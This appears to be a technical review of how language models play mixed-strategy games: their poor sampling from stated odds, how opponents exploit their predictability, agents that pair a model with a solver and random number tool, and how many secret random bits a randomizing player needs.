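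If the model does favor the right action, its owner could in principle solve for the temperature. A 70/30 split needs a ratio of 7/3, so *τ* = *g*/0.85. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured these gaps in GPT-4o on prompts that asked for particular odds. Some were larger than 14, which would require a temperature of about 17, but the model's interface allows at most 2. Very high temperatures also make tokens that aren't answers more likely. The gap changes with the wording of the prompt, so the owner would have to retune the temperature for every new situation.

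Temperature has even less effect on a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The sampler varies the wording of the reasoning, but if nearly every version favors the same action, the answer hardly varies. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to return "1" with probability 0.45, and it returned "1" in 2 of 100 separate calls. They also tested a range of requested probabilities at the maximum temperature of 2, and the results were essentially the same as at the default.

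### Six models in a lopsided game

The most thorough evidence comes from Foster, who tested three models with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three that companies offer through an interface (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The models played the lopsided version of matching pennies described earlier, with Row's top prize set to 2, 4 or 8 times the base prize. Changing this prize affects only Column's equilibrium odds, so Row should still play Top half the time. The prompt described a single simultaneous choice and listed the payoffs, without mentioning equilibrium or randomizing.

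Because models may favor certain letters or whichever option comes first, Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt. The versions combined three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both listing orders. Each public model answered every version 40 times, and each of the other models answered every version 10 times, always in a new conversation. The table covers models that reasoned but had no random number tool, and it pools their answers across the 12 versions and three base prizes from $10 to $1,000.

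| | Row plays Top, prize × 4 | Row plays Top, prize × 8 | Column plays Left, prize × 4 | Column plays Left, prize × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
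| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |

At the largest prize, every model played Top in at least 95 percent of its replies as Row. A Column player who expects this will always play Right, which raises Column's payoff from 1.5 to almost 2 base prizes and cuts Row's from 1.875 to about 1. Gemini nearly always plays Top as Row and always plays Right as Column, so a Gemini Column player would gain this advantage over a Gemini Row player.

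When the multiplier was 2, all six models, playing as Row, almost always chose the action listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen in 1,432, and the other three each did so in at least 348 of 360. The models played Top in 49 to 50 percent of these replies only because Foster listed each action first half the time. An opponent who knew the prompt could have predicted almost every choice.

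Gemma and Haiku came close to equilibrium as Column, and their answers varied even when the prompt stayed the same. In the replies that Foster read, the models mostly justified choosing Right by its larger equilibrium probability, and they justified choosing Left by its larger total payoff for the two players. Sampling determined which argument appeared, so an opponent couldn't have been sure of the answer. But nothing made the frequency of each argument match the equilibrium probabilities. When the equilibrium probability of Left fell from 25 to 12.5 percent, Gemma's share of Left fell by only 1.5 percentage points and Haiku's by 2.7.

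To measure how much an opponent could gain from this predictability, Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best response, then tested that response on the other half. The opponent earned between 16 and 56 percent more than its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model.

Most of the models had learned the relevant theory. Foster read 68 replies in full, including 16 from Gemma and 12 from Qwen. In all 28 Gemma and Qwen replies he read, the model computed the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

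On its own, such a reply loses nothing against an opponent who mixes correctly, since either action earns the same. But copies of the model nearly always break the tie the same way. Two copies of Gemma given the same Row prompt chose the same action at least 99 percent of the time.

Foster also had the three public models answer immediately, without reasoning. Their choices varied more, but for reasons irrelevant to the game. For example, Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. When Gemma played as Column at the largest prize, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased its share of Left from 28.1 to 31.7 percent, farther from the equilibrium value of 12.5 percent. Foster also tried a temperature of 2 but dropped it after 13 percent of Gemma's first batch of replies were invalid.

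### When the odds are in the prompt

The models might have failed only because they chose the wrong strategy. Foster therefore added a task with no opponent and no prizes, telling the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. The task used nine probabilities, from 1/100 to 99/100.

When the models reasoned before answering and the two letters had unequal odds, Gemma and Qwen chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their replies, and Haiku and Gemini did so in all 960 of theirs. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, whereas correct sampling would have produced about 166. Reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 percentage points with immediate answers to 18.4.

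Foster's keyword search found a pretend draw, such as an imagined die roll, in the written reasoning of 64 percent of Gemma's replies and 82 percent of Nemotron's. Yet Gemma never chose the less likely letter. When a model writes about rolling a die, it generates a plausible continuation of the text, and the result doesn't have the probabilities of a die.

Yang and Zhang found the same pattern in eight earlier models. As the requested probability of "1" passed one half, the share of "1" answers jumped from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. Even a tiny difference in the stated odds outweighed a strong bias toward one word. With equal odds, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" much more often than "moon", but it never chose "sun" when the prompt gave that word a probability of 49 percent.

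Another test used a practical problem from genetics. A fragment of RNA matches two genes equally well, and earlier fragments have matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. To keep the totals accurate, a program should assign such fragments to gene A 40 percent of the time. All five models given the problem worked this out but almost never chose A.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

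Jang and colleagues compared how well GPT-4o samples from a distribution with how well it describes one. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. If the target is 70/30 and the model always gives the first answer, the distance is 0.3. They tried eight prompts that asked for one sample per call, including some with step-by-step reasoning, and made 200 calls for each target. The average distance was between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked the model to describe the distribution in a single call, the distance was 0.03.

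The model could not produce a usable random number either. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 percent of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model returned 37 in 52 percent of calls.

Much of this problem appears after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues compared three small models before and after this further training.

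| Model family | Average distance before instruction training | Average distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In another model, OLMo 2, the distance grew with each stage of training, from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after training with rewards for verifiably correct answers. Additional training alone doesn't explain the increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained on much more computer code, but not on instructions, sampled slightly better than the original.

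A plausible reason is that this training rewards individual answers. If one answer earns the highest reward, a model does best by giving it every time, and a single answer can't show whether a hundred would have the right frequencies. Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding groups of samples instead, but they haven't tested this. Models from before instruction training wouldn't solve the problem, since all three failed on targets with five unequal options.

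### Alternation and quotas

Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row at stated odds and showed it a record of its earlier choices, which it could use to correct its odds. When the odds were equal, five of the six models chose each letter about half the time, but they did so by switching letters after 80 to 99 percent of their decisions. In ordinary matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on a switch would win an average of 0.60 to 0.98 per round against such a player.

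All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas fair coin tosses would do this in about 12 of 48. If a player always splits its ten choices evenly, anyone who has seen the first nine can work out the tenth. When the prompt gave a letter a probability of one third, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 for independent draws.

The same thing happens when a model gives several answers in one reply. Yang and Zhang asked models for two answers, each "1" with a probability just under one half. The first was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". When asked for ten answers, the models also compensated for earlier ones, and the totals varied much less than they should have.

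Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, show that such a player can lose badly even when its frequencies match the equilibrium. They had copies of older models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, play each other at matching pennies for 50 rounds. The prompt listed all earlier moves and stated that the equilibrium is 50/50. At temperature zero, two copies of Llama 3 70B alternated between heads and tails in step with each other. Both played each side exactly half the time, so their distance from equilibrium was zero, but the player who wanted to match won all 50 rounds. Two copies of Qwen2.5 72B did the same. The losing copy kept alternating even though the pattern was visible in the moves listed in its prompt.

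No model can mix at temperature zero, but even at a temperature of 0.7, the three larger models kept their frequencies close to 50/50 by alternating often. A test of mixing therefore has to check both how often each action appears and whether past moves help predict the next one.

### Recognizing when to randomize

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, separated the decision to randomize from the ability to do it. The models played a game in which each of two players has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both players choose a horse they haven't used yet, and the faster one wins a point. The equilibrium strategy is to pick each remaining horse with equal probability, though this isn't obvious from the rules. Before every move, software privately gave each model a randomly chosen horse, which it could use or ignore.

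Five models from 2025 played ten tournaments in each pairing. The weaker ones mostly ignored the random suggestions, even when the prompt stated that equal odds were the equilibrium. The stronger models followed the suggestions much more often when they had this hint and faced another strong model. Against weak opponents, they chose their own horses instead and won more by exploiting the opponent's habits. When the prompt included the ancient Chinese story behind the game and encouraged clever play, even strong models sometimes used fixed plans. One strong model, o4-mini, raised the possibility early on that equal odds were optimal but later argued against it. The sample is small, but the results suggest that recognizing the need to randomize is a separate obstacle. Foster's results also suggest this, since several models often left a random number tool unused in the game.

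Presenting a game as a story can also lead a model to try to outguess its opponent instead of mixing. Yang and Zhang described a startup that must choose between a luxury and an affordable product while a dominant rival tries to match its choice. The startup earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the two match. Choosing luxury with probability 0.6 guarantees an average of $6 million whichever product the rival chooses, because 0.6 × 10 and 0.4 × 15 are both 6. In the reply they reproduce, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the rival would block the $15 million option and concluded that luxury would almost certainly earn $10 million. A rival who ran the same model on the same prompt could predict this reasoning, choose luxury too, and leave the startup with nothing.

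### How people compare

People make some of the same mistakes. In Goeree and Holt's original experiment, 96 percent of the subjects in Row's position chose Top when the prize was largest, about the same share as the models. In the laboratory research that Foster summarizes, a group's overall frequencies often approach equilibrium while individual players depart from it. Tennis players and soccer penalty takers, who play such games repeatedly for high stakes, come closer to equilibrium.

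When people are given stated odds, however, they often match their choices to the probabilities, even when they would do better by always choosing the likelier option. This error is in the opposite direction from the models' error. People also differ from one another, so an opponent has to study each person separately, whereas what it learns from one copy of a model applies to every other copy with a similar prompt.

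Some people use outside help to randomize. Foster cites an experiment in which 29 percent of subjects paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose between two lotteries. Yang describes a human player of the horse game who kept losing with fixed plans. The results evened out after the player began randomizing with prime numbers.

### Getting randomness out of text

Two methods try to improve a model's sampling through the prompt alone. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapts rejection sampling, a standard technique that turns draws with the wrong odds into draws with the right ones. Ordinary software tosses a fair coin to propose a 0 or a 1. The model reads the proposed value and the target odds, then accepts or rejects the value. If the model rejects it, the software tosses again.

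Suppose the target probability of 1 is 0.3. The model should accept every 0, and accept a 1 with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Each attempt then produces an accepted 0 with probability 0.5 and an accepted 1 with probability about 0.214, so 1 makes up 0.214/0.714 = 30 percent of the accepted results.

The method reduced Llama 3.1 70B's average error across 101 target probabilities from about 20 percentage points to 6. It also helped the three other models that Xiao and colleagues tested. Simpler changes were less reliable. Stating the probabilities of both outcomes halved Llama's error compared with stating only the probability of the outcome 1, but other models did best with other wordings. Longer reasoning had no consistent effect.

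Part of the improvement comes from the outside coin. A model that always picks the likelier option, and so accepts a 1 whenever the correct acceptance probability is above one half, contributes no randomness. With this method, it would still produce a 1 never, half the time or always, depending on the target, which would cut its average error over all targets from 25 percentage points to about 14. To reduce the error further, the model must accept or reject at random with roughly the right probabilities, and for this the method still relies on the token sampler.

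*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) prompts the model to write a random string and then use it to select an action, without an outside source of randomness. A common method is to add up the numerical codes of the characters, divide by the number of actions and take the remainder. For example, the characters in "k7Q" have codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. With three actions, the remainder is 0, so the model plays the first action.

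Adding many characters works because their biases tend to cancel out. Let *dᵢ* be the total variation distance between equal odds and the remainder that character *i* leaves when divided by *M*. If the characters are independent and *M* is prime, the distance of the final result from equal odds is at most

$$
\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i .
$$

With three actions and a distance of 0.2 for each character, the bound is about 0.28 for one character and 0.00007 for ten. Characters written by a language model aren't independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for dependent characters if each one keeps some minimum uncertainty and the model uses a more elaborate calculation.

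They tested five models on equal and unequal odds and measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With equal odds for rock, paper and scissors, DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 0.106 to 0.005, GPT-4o's from 0.061 to 0.007, and QwQ-32B's from 0.105 to 0.002. A pseudorandom generator had an error of 0.003 with the same number of draws. DeepSeek-R1 also came close to the generator when the odds were 10, 20 and 70 percent.

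By contrast, Jang and colleagues found that step-by-step sampling instructions didn't help GPT-4o, probably because those instructions relied on a single random number, and the numbers the model picks most often are easy to guess. A long string combines many small uncertainties. The string method can still fail if the model uses only the first character, or if a small model gets the arithmetic wrong.

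Misaki and Akiba also tested the method in rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that look for patterns. Over matches of 100 games, the model's average score stayed near zero with the method, but it lost points when simply told to choose randomly. The programs could see both players' past moves, but none had a copy of the model. Someone with a copy can learn the odds of each move, but would have to reproduce the string to know which move the model will pick.

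The string's uncertainty comes from the token sampler, and the step from string to action adds no randomness. Misaki and Akiba also found that a model can write complicated-looking strings at temperature zero, especially after long reasoning. Such a string isn't secret, though, because anyone who runs the same model on the same prompt in the same way gets the same string.

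## Language models with a solver and a random number tool

Language models are poor at choosing equilibrium odds and at sampling from them, but ordinary software does both well. An agent can therefore use its model to describe the situation, a solver (a program that computes equilibrium strategies) to calculate the odds, and a random number tool to make the draw. The table shows such an agent in the earlier worked example, where row 1 has payoffs of 2 or −1, row 2 has payoffs of −1 or 1, and the equilibrium odds are 0.4 for row 1 and 0.6 for row 2.

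| Step | In the worked example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the game formally | The model writes down two rows, two columns and four payoffs | It gets a payoff wrong, omits an action or misstates what a player can see |
| 2. Compute an equilibrium | The solver returns 0.4 and 0.6 | The game is too large to solve accurately, or the model skips the solver |
| 3. Request a random number | The tool returns 0.71 | The model doesn't ask, or the opponent can predict or see the number |
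| 4. Map the number to an action | Row 1 if the number is below 0.4, otherwise row 2 | The model uses the wrong odds, or picks the rule after seeing the number |
| 5. Play the action | The agent plays row 2 | The model overrules the result, or software misreads its reply |

The tool's number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is below 0.4 in 40 percent of cases. The rule "row 1 if the number is at least 0.6" gives the same odds, but the agent has to choose one rule before drawing the number. If the number is 0.71, the rule in the table gives row 2 and the alternative gives row 1, so a model that chooses the rule afterward is choosing the action.

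### Giving the model random numbers

*Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) reports an early test in which Mistral v0.3, a small open model, played matching pennies 1,000 times. The model chose heads 77.9 percent of the time, and 81.6 percent when the prompt told it to play the equilibrium. When Silva asked for the choice in Python code instead, the model wrote a correct program that picked heads or tails with equal odds. Its code for rock-paper-scissors also gave each move equal odds.

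The model failed when Silva changed the payoffs. In one version, paper earned 2 instead of 1 for beating rock, which makes the equilibrium odds 1/4 rock, 1/4 paper and 1/2 scissors. The model again wrote code with equal odds. An opponent who always plays paper against that code wins 2 a third of the time and loses 1 a third of the time, for an average gain of 1/3 per round.

Foster gave the six models from the lopsided pennies game a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The prompt allowed up to four draws per decision and left the model to decide whether to use the tool, how to use the number and what to answer.

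When the prompt also stated the odds, the tool reduced the models' errors to about the level expected from perfect sampling. Claude Haiku 5.5's average error fell from 16.80 to 2.13 percentage points, GPT-6 Luna's from 18.65 to 2.69, and Gemma 4's from 17.63 to 0.94. Perfect sampling with the same numbers of replies would show an error of about 2.5 points for Haiku and Luna and 1.3 for Gemma. Nearly every choice matched one of the two correct mapping rules, but when the odds were equal, Gemma's choices fitted the alternative rule in 201 of 480 decisions. At even odds the two rules give opposite actions for every number, so Gemma could pick its letter after seeing the draw and still match one of them. Its overall split nevertheless stayed close to even.

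The tool helped less in the game, where the models had to find the odds themselves. In the table, the share of decisions with a draw covers only the games where Row's prize was 4 or 8 times the base prize. The other columns cover all three prize levels, and the opponent's gain is a percentage of its equilibrium payoff.

| | Decisions with a draw | Frequency error without tool (points) | Frequency error with tool (points) | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
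|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 17.3 | 2.2 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 19.5 | 4.8 | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 94% | 25.2 | 5.4 | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 22.2 | 8.5 | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 17.1 | 12.0 | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 18.5 | 19.1 | 24.1% | 11.1% |

An opponent could still gain about 4 to 14 percent against four of the models. The gains against Haiku and Luna are statistically indistinguishable from zero. But Luna's estimate is almost the same as Qwen's, and Foster collected only a quarter as many replies from Luna.

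Gemma and Nemotron failed in different ways. Gemma drew a number in 98 percent of decisions when the prize multiplier was 2, but rarely once one prize stood out. At the largest prize, it still played Top 99 percent of the time. Nemotron usually drew a number but used the wrong odds. As Column at the largest prize, it played Left 31 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent.

### Computing the odds

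A model can calculate the equilibrium probabilities itself, but unreliably when the game is unfamiliar. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, unnamed zero-sum games with random payoffs. The best of its four answers was close to equilibrium in 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. The test was lenient, since always choosing the best pure strategy passed it in 72 percent of the two-action games.

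Training on a solver's answers to two- and three-action games raised the model's success on five-action games to 61 percent, or 33 percent if only the first answer counted. Rewarding it for low exploitability instead averaged 37 percent, but three training runs ranged from 14 to 58 percent. Nie and colleagues also show that the model learns nothing about strategy from self-play in which each answer plays both sides of a zero-sum game, because its reward in one role cancels its reward in the other. A linear program solves all these games exactly, so an agent that can call a solver gains little from this training.

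For larger games with hidden information, solvers commonly use counterfactual regret minimization, which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program plays against itself many times. At each decision point *I*, it records a regret for every action *a*, which is how much more that action would have earned than the strategy it used. In the notation of Li, slightly simplified, the total regret after *T* rounds and the odds for the next round are

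$$
R_T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[v_t(I,a)-v_t(I)\big],
\qquad
\sigma_{T+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(R_T(I,a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R_T(I,b),0)} .
$$

Here *vₜ*(*I*) is the player's expected payoff at that point in round *t*, weighted by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead there, and *vₜ*(*I*, *a*) is the same quantity if the player takes action *a*.

In the worked example, suppose both sides start with equal odds. Row 1 then earns 0.5 and row 2 earns 0, while the mix earns 0.25. The agent's regrets are 0.25 for row 1 and −0.25 for row 2, so it plays row 1 with certainty in the next round. The opponent's regrets lead it to play column 2, where row 1 earns −1 and row 2 would have earned 1. The agent's total regrets become 0.25 and 1.75, and its probability of playing row 1 falls to 0.25/2 = 0.125. This probability keeps rising and falling, but its average over all rounds converges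 to 0.4.

The average matters because the latest odds may never settle. In the rock-paper-scissors tests in *GARIP* (2026), plain self-play still had an exploitability of 1.999 after 5,000 steps, out of a maximum of 2 summed over both players. A method that stabilizes self-play with a running average reached 0.0003.

Good solvers come very close to equilibrium. For Leduc poker, which has 936 decision points, *StratFormer* (2026) used a million rounds of counterfactual regret minimization to bring exploitability below 0.000001. In no-limit Texas hold'em, a far larger game, the commercial solver used in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) reaches equilibrium to within 0.3 percent of the current pot in two-player situations.

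### Stating the right game

A solver gives a precise answer to whatever game it receives, even if that isn't the game the agent is playing. In *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) had language models translate written descriptions of games into input for Gambit, a standard program for analyzing games. Their best model, GPT-4o, translated each of the 18 test games correctly at least once in five attempts. It was correct on every attempt for all seven games without hidden information, but for only four of the eleven with hidden information. For Kuhn's three-card poker, two of its five attempts were correct.

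The hard part is recording what each player can see. Gambit's format lists moves in order, even when players move simultaneously, so the input must specify that the second player doesn't know the first player's move. If the model omitted this from the worked example and listed the agent first, the solver would be solving a game in which the opponent sees the agent's row and can always answer with the damaging column. Both rows would then earn −1, and the solver could return "always row 1" as an optimal strategy.

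This mistake causes no error message. GPT-4o failed all five attempts at rock-paper-scissors when it had only error messages to help it fix its code. It succeeded in all five after Deng and colleagues added a separate step for working out what each player knows.

Other systems have the model write a whole game as a program. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) combines such programs with an algorithm that searches for good moves. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduces the approach for Connect Four, where the program and search together beat the same model playing directly by 29 games to 1. Because Connect Four has no hidden information, this result is evidence for delegating calculation, not for mixing.

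*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) describes how software can check a translation of a small game by querying every pair of actions and comparing the payoffs with known values. An agent in a real contest may not have these values. In the pipeline in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), a language model assigns the payoffs and an exact calculation then finds the equilibria, so the equilibria can be no better than the model's estimates.

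People also misdescribe games. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper, which stated payoffs for a bluffing game that didn't match those in the software. An exact solution of the implemented game gave an equilibrium bluffing rate of 2/3, not 0.340.

Small errors in the payoff table cause only small losses. Nie and colleagues prove that if no payoff is wrong by more than *δ*, the exploitability of a fixed pair of strategies, summed over both players, changes by at most 2*δ*. An agent that plays the solver's strategy for the wrong table therefore falls at most 2*δ* per round short of the true game's value. In the earlier example, where the table lists a prize as 2 but it is really 1, this limit is 2 and the actual shortfall is 0.2. The theorem doesn't cover actions missing from the table or mistakes about what players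 can see.

### Poker agents that call a solver

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) built ToolPoker by training a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to query a solver before each move. The table shows how many chips ToolPoker won or lost over 100 games against programs based on counterfactual regret minimization.

| Version of the model | Leduc poker | Limit Texas hold'em |
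|---|---|---|
| Original | −68.5 | −101.0 |
| Trained on solver-based examples and rewards, but without a solver during play | −34.0 | −70.2 |
| ToolPoker, with a solver during play | −3.0 | −5.0 |

Dai and colleagues attribute ToolPoker's remaining losses to occasional errors in calling the solver. They also trained a version on expert examples and then through self-play, with winning as the reward. That version lost 103.5 chips in Leduc, more than the original model.

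These results show that the solver greatly improved the model's play, but chips won against an equilibrium opponent don't measure exploitability. A player who always chose the same action from each equilibrium mix would break even against that opponent on average, but an opponent who knew the player's choices could exploit them. To test the defense, researchers would need to compute a best response to the probabilities with which the agent actually chooses its actions.

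The same reasoning helps interpret a 2026 benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, in which the best model, GPT-5.3, lost about 16 big blinds per 100 hands to a near-equilibrium program. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. Losses this large must come mainly from actions that the equilibrium strategy never takes, since choosing among the equilibrium actions at the wrong frequencies loses almost nothing against that opponent.

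Wang and colleagues turned a solver's output into short written rules to improve the model's own judgment. With these rules in the prompt, the average distance between the models' stated odds and the solver's fell from 0.211 to 0.100 across eight model configurations. The models' most likely action matched the solver's in 76.1 percent of cases, up from 57.2 percent. *PokerSkill* (2026) also avoids calling a solver, and combines detailed written rules with the model's reading of each situation. Both approaches could help when no solver is available during play, but neither makes the agent as accurate as a solver.

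### From a correct analysis to the move

A model may have the right information and still not act on it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models in repeated two-action games and two other, more complex games. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's estimates of hidden facts, such as the opponent's odds, from its internal activity. These internal estimates were usually more accurate than the ones the model gave when asked.

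They then altered the internal activity to shift the model's estimate of the opponent's strategy. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices in the expected direction in only about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. For one model playing a version of Kuhn poker, the figure was close to chance.

The order of the options biased the model's choice. The model often gave the best response to its own internal estimate a probability above 0.9 when that action came first in the prompt, but a much lower probability when it came second, even if the estimate clearly favored it. Writing the estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't reliably increase payoffs.

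In the two-action games, the models had to answer with a single letter, so the results may not carry over to models that reason first. But written reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will act on its conclusions. Dai and colleagues describe a small model that correctly judged its poker hand weak, concluded that it should fold, and then raised. Foster's models often calculated the equilibrium correctly but then chose a single action.

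A fault in the surrounding software can have the same effect. The audit of the bluffing game found that a limit of 1,024 tokens had cut off many replies from reasoning models. The software recorded a default move in their place, and these defaults made up 99.5 percent of one model's entries for that game. An agent with this fault almost always plays the same action, however good its odds and random numbers are.

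### Whether the model may overrule the draw

Foster's prompt left the final decision to the model. An owner could instead have software play the drawn action directly, so the model could not change it.

The model may have good reason to object, because it may know something the payoff table leaves out. Suppose the agent in the worked example learns just before its move that row 1 would lose 5 instead of 1 against column 2. If it still plays row 1 with probability 0.4, an opponent who chooses column 2 can reduce its expected payoff to 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 1 = −1.4. The correct probability is now 2/9, which guarantees an expected payoff of −1/3. Overruling can also help against weak opponents, as it did for the strong models in Yang's horse game.

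But if the model can reject draws it doesn't like, the agent no longer plays the solver's odds. Suppose the large prize tempts it to switch to row 1 in a fraction *r* of the cases where it draws row 2. Its probability of row 1 rises to 0.4 + 0.6*r*, and its guaranteed payoff falls to

$$
1-2(0.4+0.6r)=0.2-1.2r .
$$

Switching one time in six reduces the guarantee to zero. Asking for another number also lowers the guarantee. If the model draws once more whenever it gets row 2, it plays row 1 with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 and can guarantee only −0.28. An opponent with a copy of the model could also learn what persuades it to switch, then send it a message designed to do that.

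The owner can keep much of the benefit of the model's judgment by letting the model object only before the draw. If the model finds an error in the payoff table, it can correct the table and run the solver again. The software then locks the odds and the mapping rule, draws one number and plays the result without showing it to the model. In the example with the larger loss, this restores the guarantee of −1/3. But the model can no longer override a play that results from a mistake in the table, so the owner should check the table with particular care.

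Foster recommends prescribing the odds and supplying a random number tool whenever the right odds are known. A stricter design would also bind the agent to the result. This would have changed little in the task with stated odds, where the models nearly always followed the numbers they drew, but it would have prevented Gemma from skipping the draw in the game.

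## How many secret random bits the defense needs

An agent that plays its draws faithfully still needs something to draw from, and a long match can use up its supply. Entropy measures how much each draw costs. For a mix with probabilities *pᵢ*, it is

$$
H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i
$$

bits. A fair choice between heads and tails costs 1 bit, equal odds for rock, paper and scissors cost 1.58, and the 0.4/0.6 mix from the earlier worked example costs 0.97. According to Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria*, entropy gives the number of random bits a player needs to sample the mix exactly, up to an additive constant.

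A thousand rounds of matching pennies therefore take 1,000 secret bits. The agent can't reuse old bits, because the opponent has seen the moves they produced. Software often has far fewer secret bits than this, because a pseudorandom generator's output contains no more uncertainty than its seed, however long the output is.

### What a shortage costs

In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) showed that if an agent has fewer than *n*(1 − *g*) random bits for *n* rounds, an opponent who knows its program can win at least *g* per round on average. The opponent needs no random bits, but it may need an enormous amount of computing time.

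The proof gives the opponent a procedure:

1. List every string of random bits the agent might hold. With *k* bits there are 2ᵏ strings, and the program shows what the agent would play with each.
2. In each round, bet on the move that most of the remaining strings produce.
3. After the round, discard every string that would have produced a different move.

Suppose the agent has two secret bits for three rounds. It plays the first bit, then the second, and in the third round shows heads if the two bits are equal and tails if they differ.

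| Secret bits | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Heads | Heads | Heads |
| 01 | Heads | Tails | Tails |
| 10 | Tails | Heads | Tails |
| 11 | Tails | Tails | Heads |

Heads and tails are equally common in every column, so each move looks fair on its own. The opponent breaks even on average in the first two rounds. Those two moves leave only one possible string, so the opponent wins the third round for certain, for an average gain of 1/3 per round.

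No cleverer program can avoid this. Suppose a share *p* of the remaining strings produce the majority move. The opponent's expected winnings are *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. Now measure its uncertainty by the base-2 logarithm of the number of remaining strings. If the majority move appears, a share *p* of the strings survive and the uncertainty falls by −log₂ *p*. Otherwise it falls by −log₂(1 − *p*). The expected fall is therefore the entropy *H*(*p*) of the agent's move, and

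$$
(2p-1) + H(p) \ge 1 .
$$

| Share producing the majority move | Expected winnings | Expected fall in uncertainty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) prove the inequality in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* using the concavity of the entropy curve. Between *p* = 1/2 and *p* = 1, the curve therefore never falls below the straight line 2 − 2*p* that joins its endpoints.

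Over *n* rounds, the opponent's expected winnings plus the expected fall in uncertainty are at least *n*. The uncertainty starts at *k* bits and can't go below zero, so it can fall by at most *k*. The opponent's expected winnings are therefore at least *n* − *k*, an average of at least 1 − *k*/*n* per round.

### Two shortages in numbers

An agent with 900 bits for 1,000 rounds loses at least 100 coins on average, or 0.1 per round. It can limit its loss to that by playing at random for 900 rounds and conceding the last 100. Spreading the bits evenly would be worse, because a biased coin with an entropy of 0.9 bits lands on its likelier side about 68 percent of the time, and an opponent who always bet on that side would win 0.37 coins per round.

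An agent that uses a 32-bit seed for 1,000 rounds loses at least 968 coins, an average of 0.968 per round. If the generator's output looks random, each round rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so the opponent can identify the right one after about 32 rounds and win every round after that. A computer that tests a million seeds per second would get through all 4.3 billion in 72 minutes.

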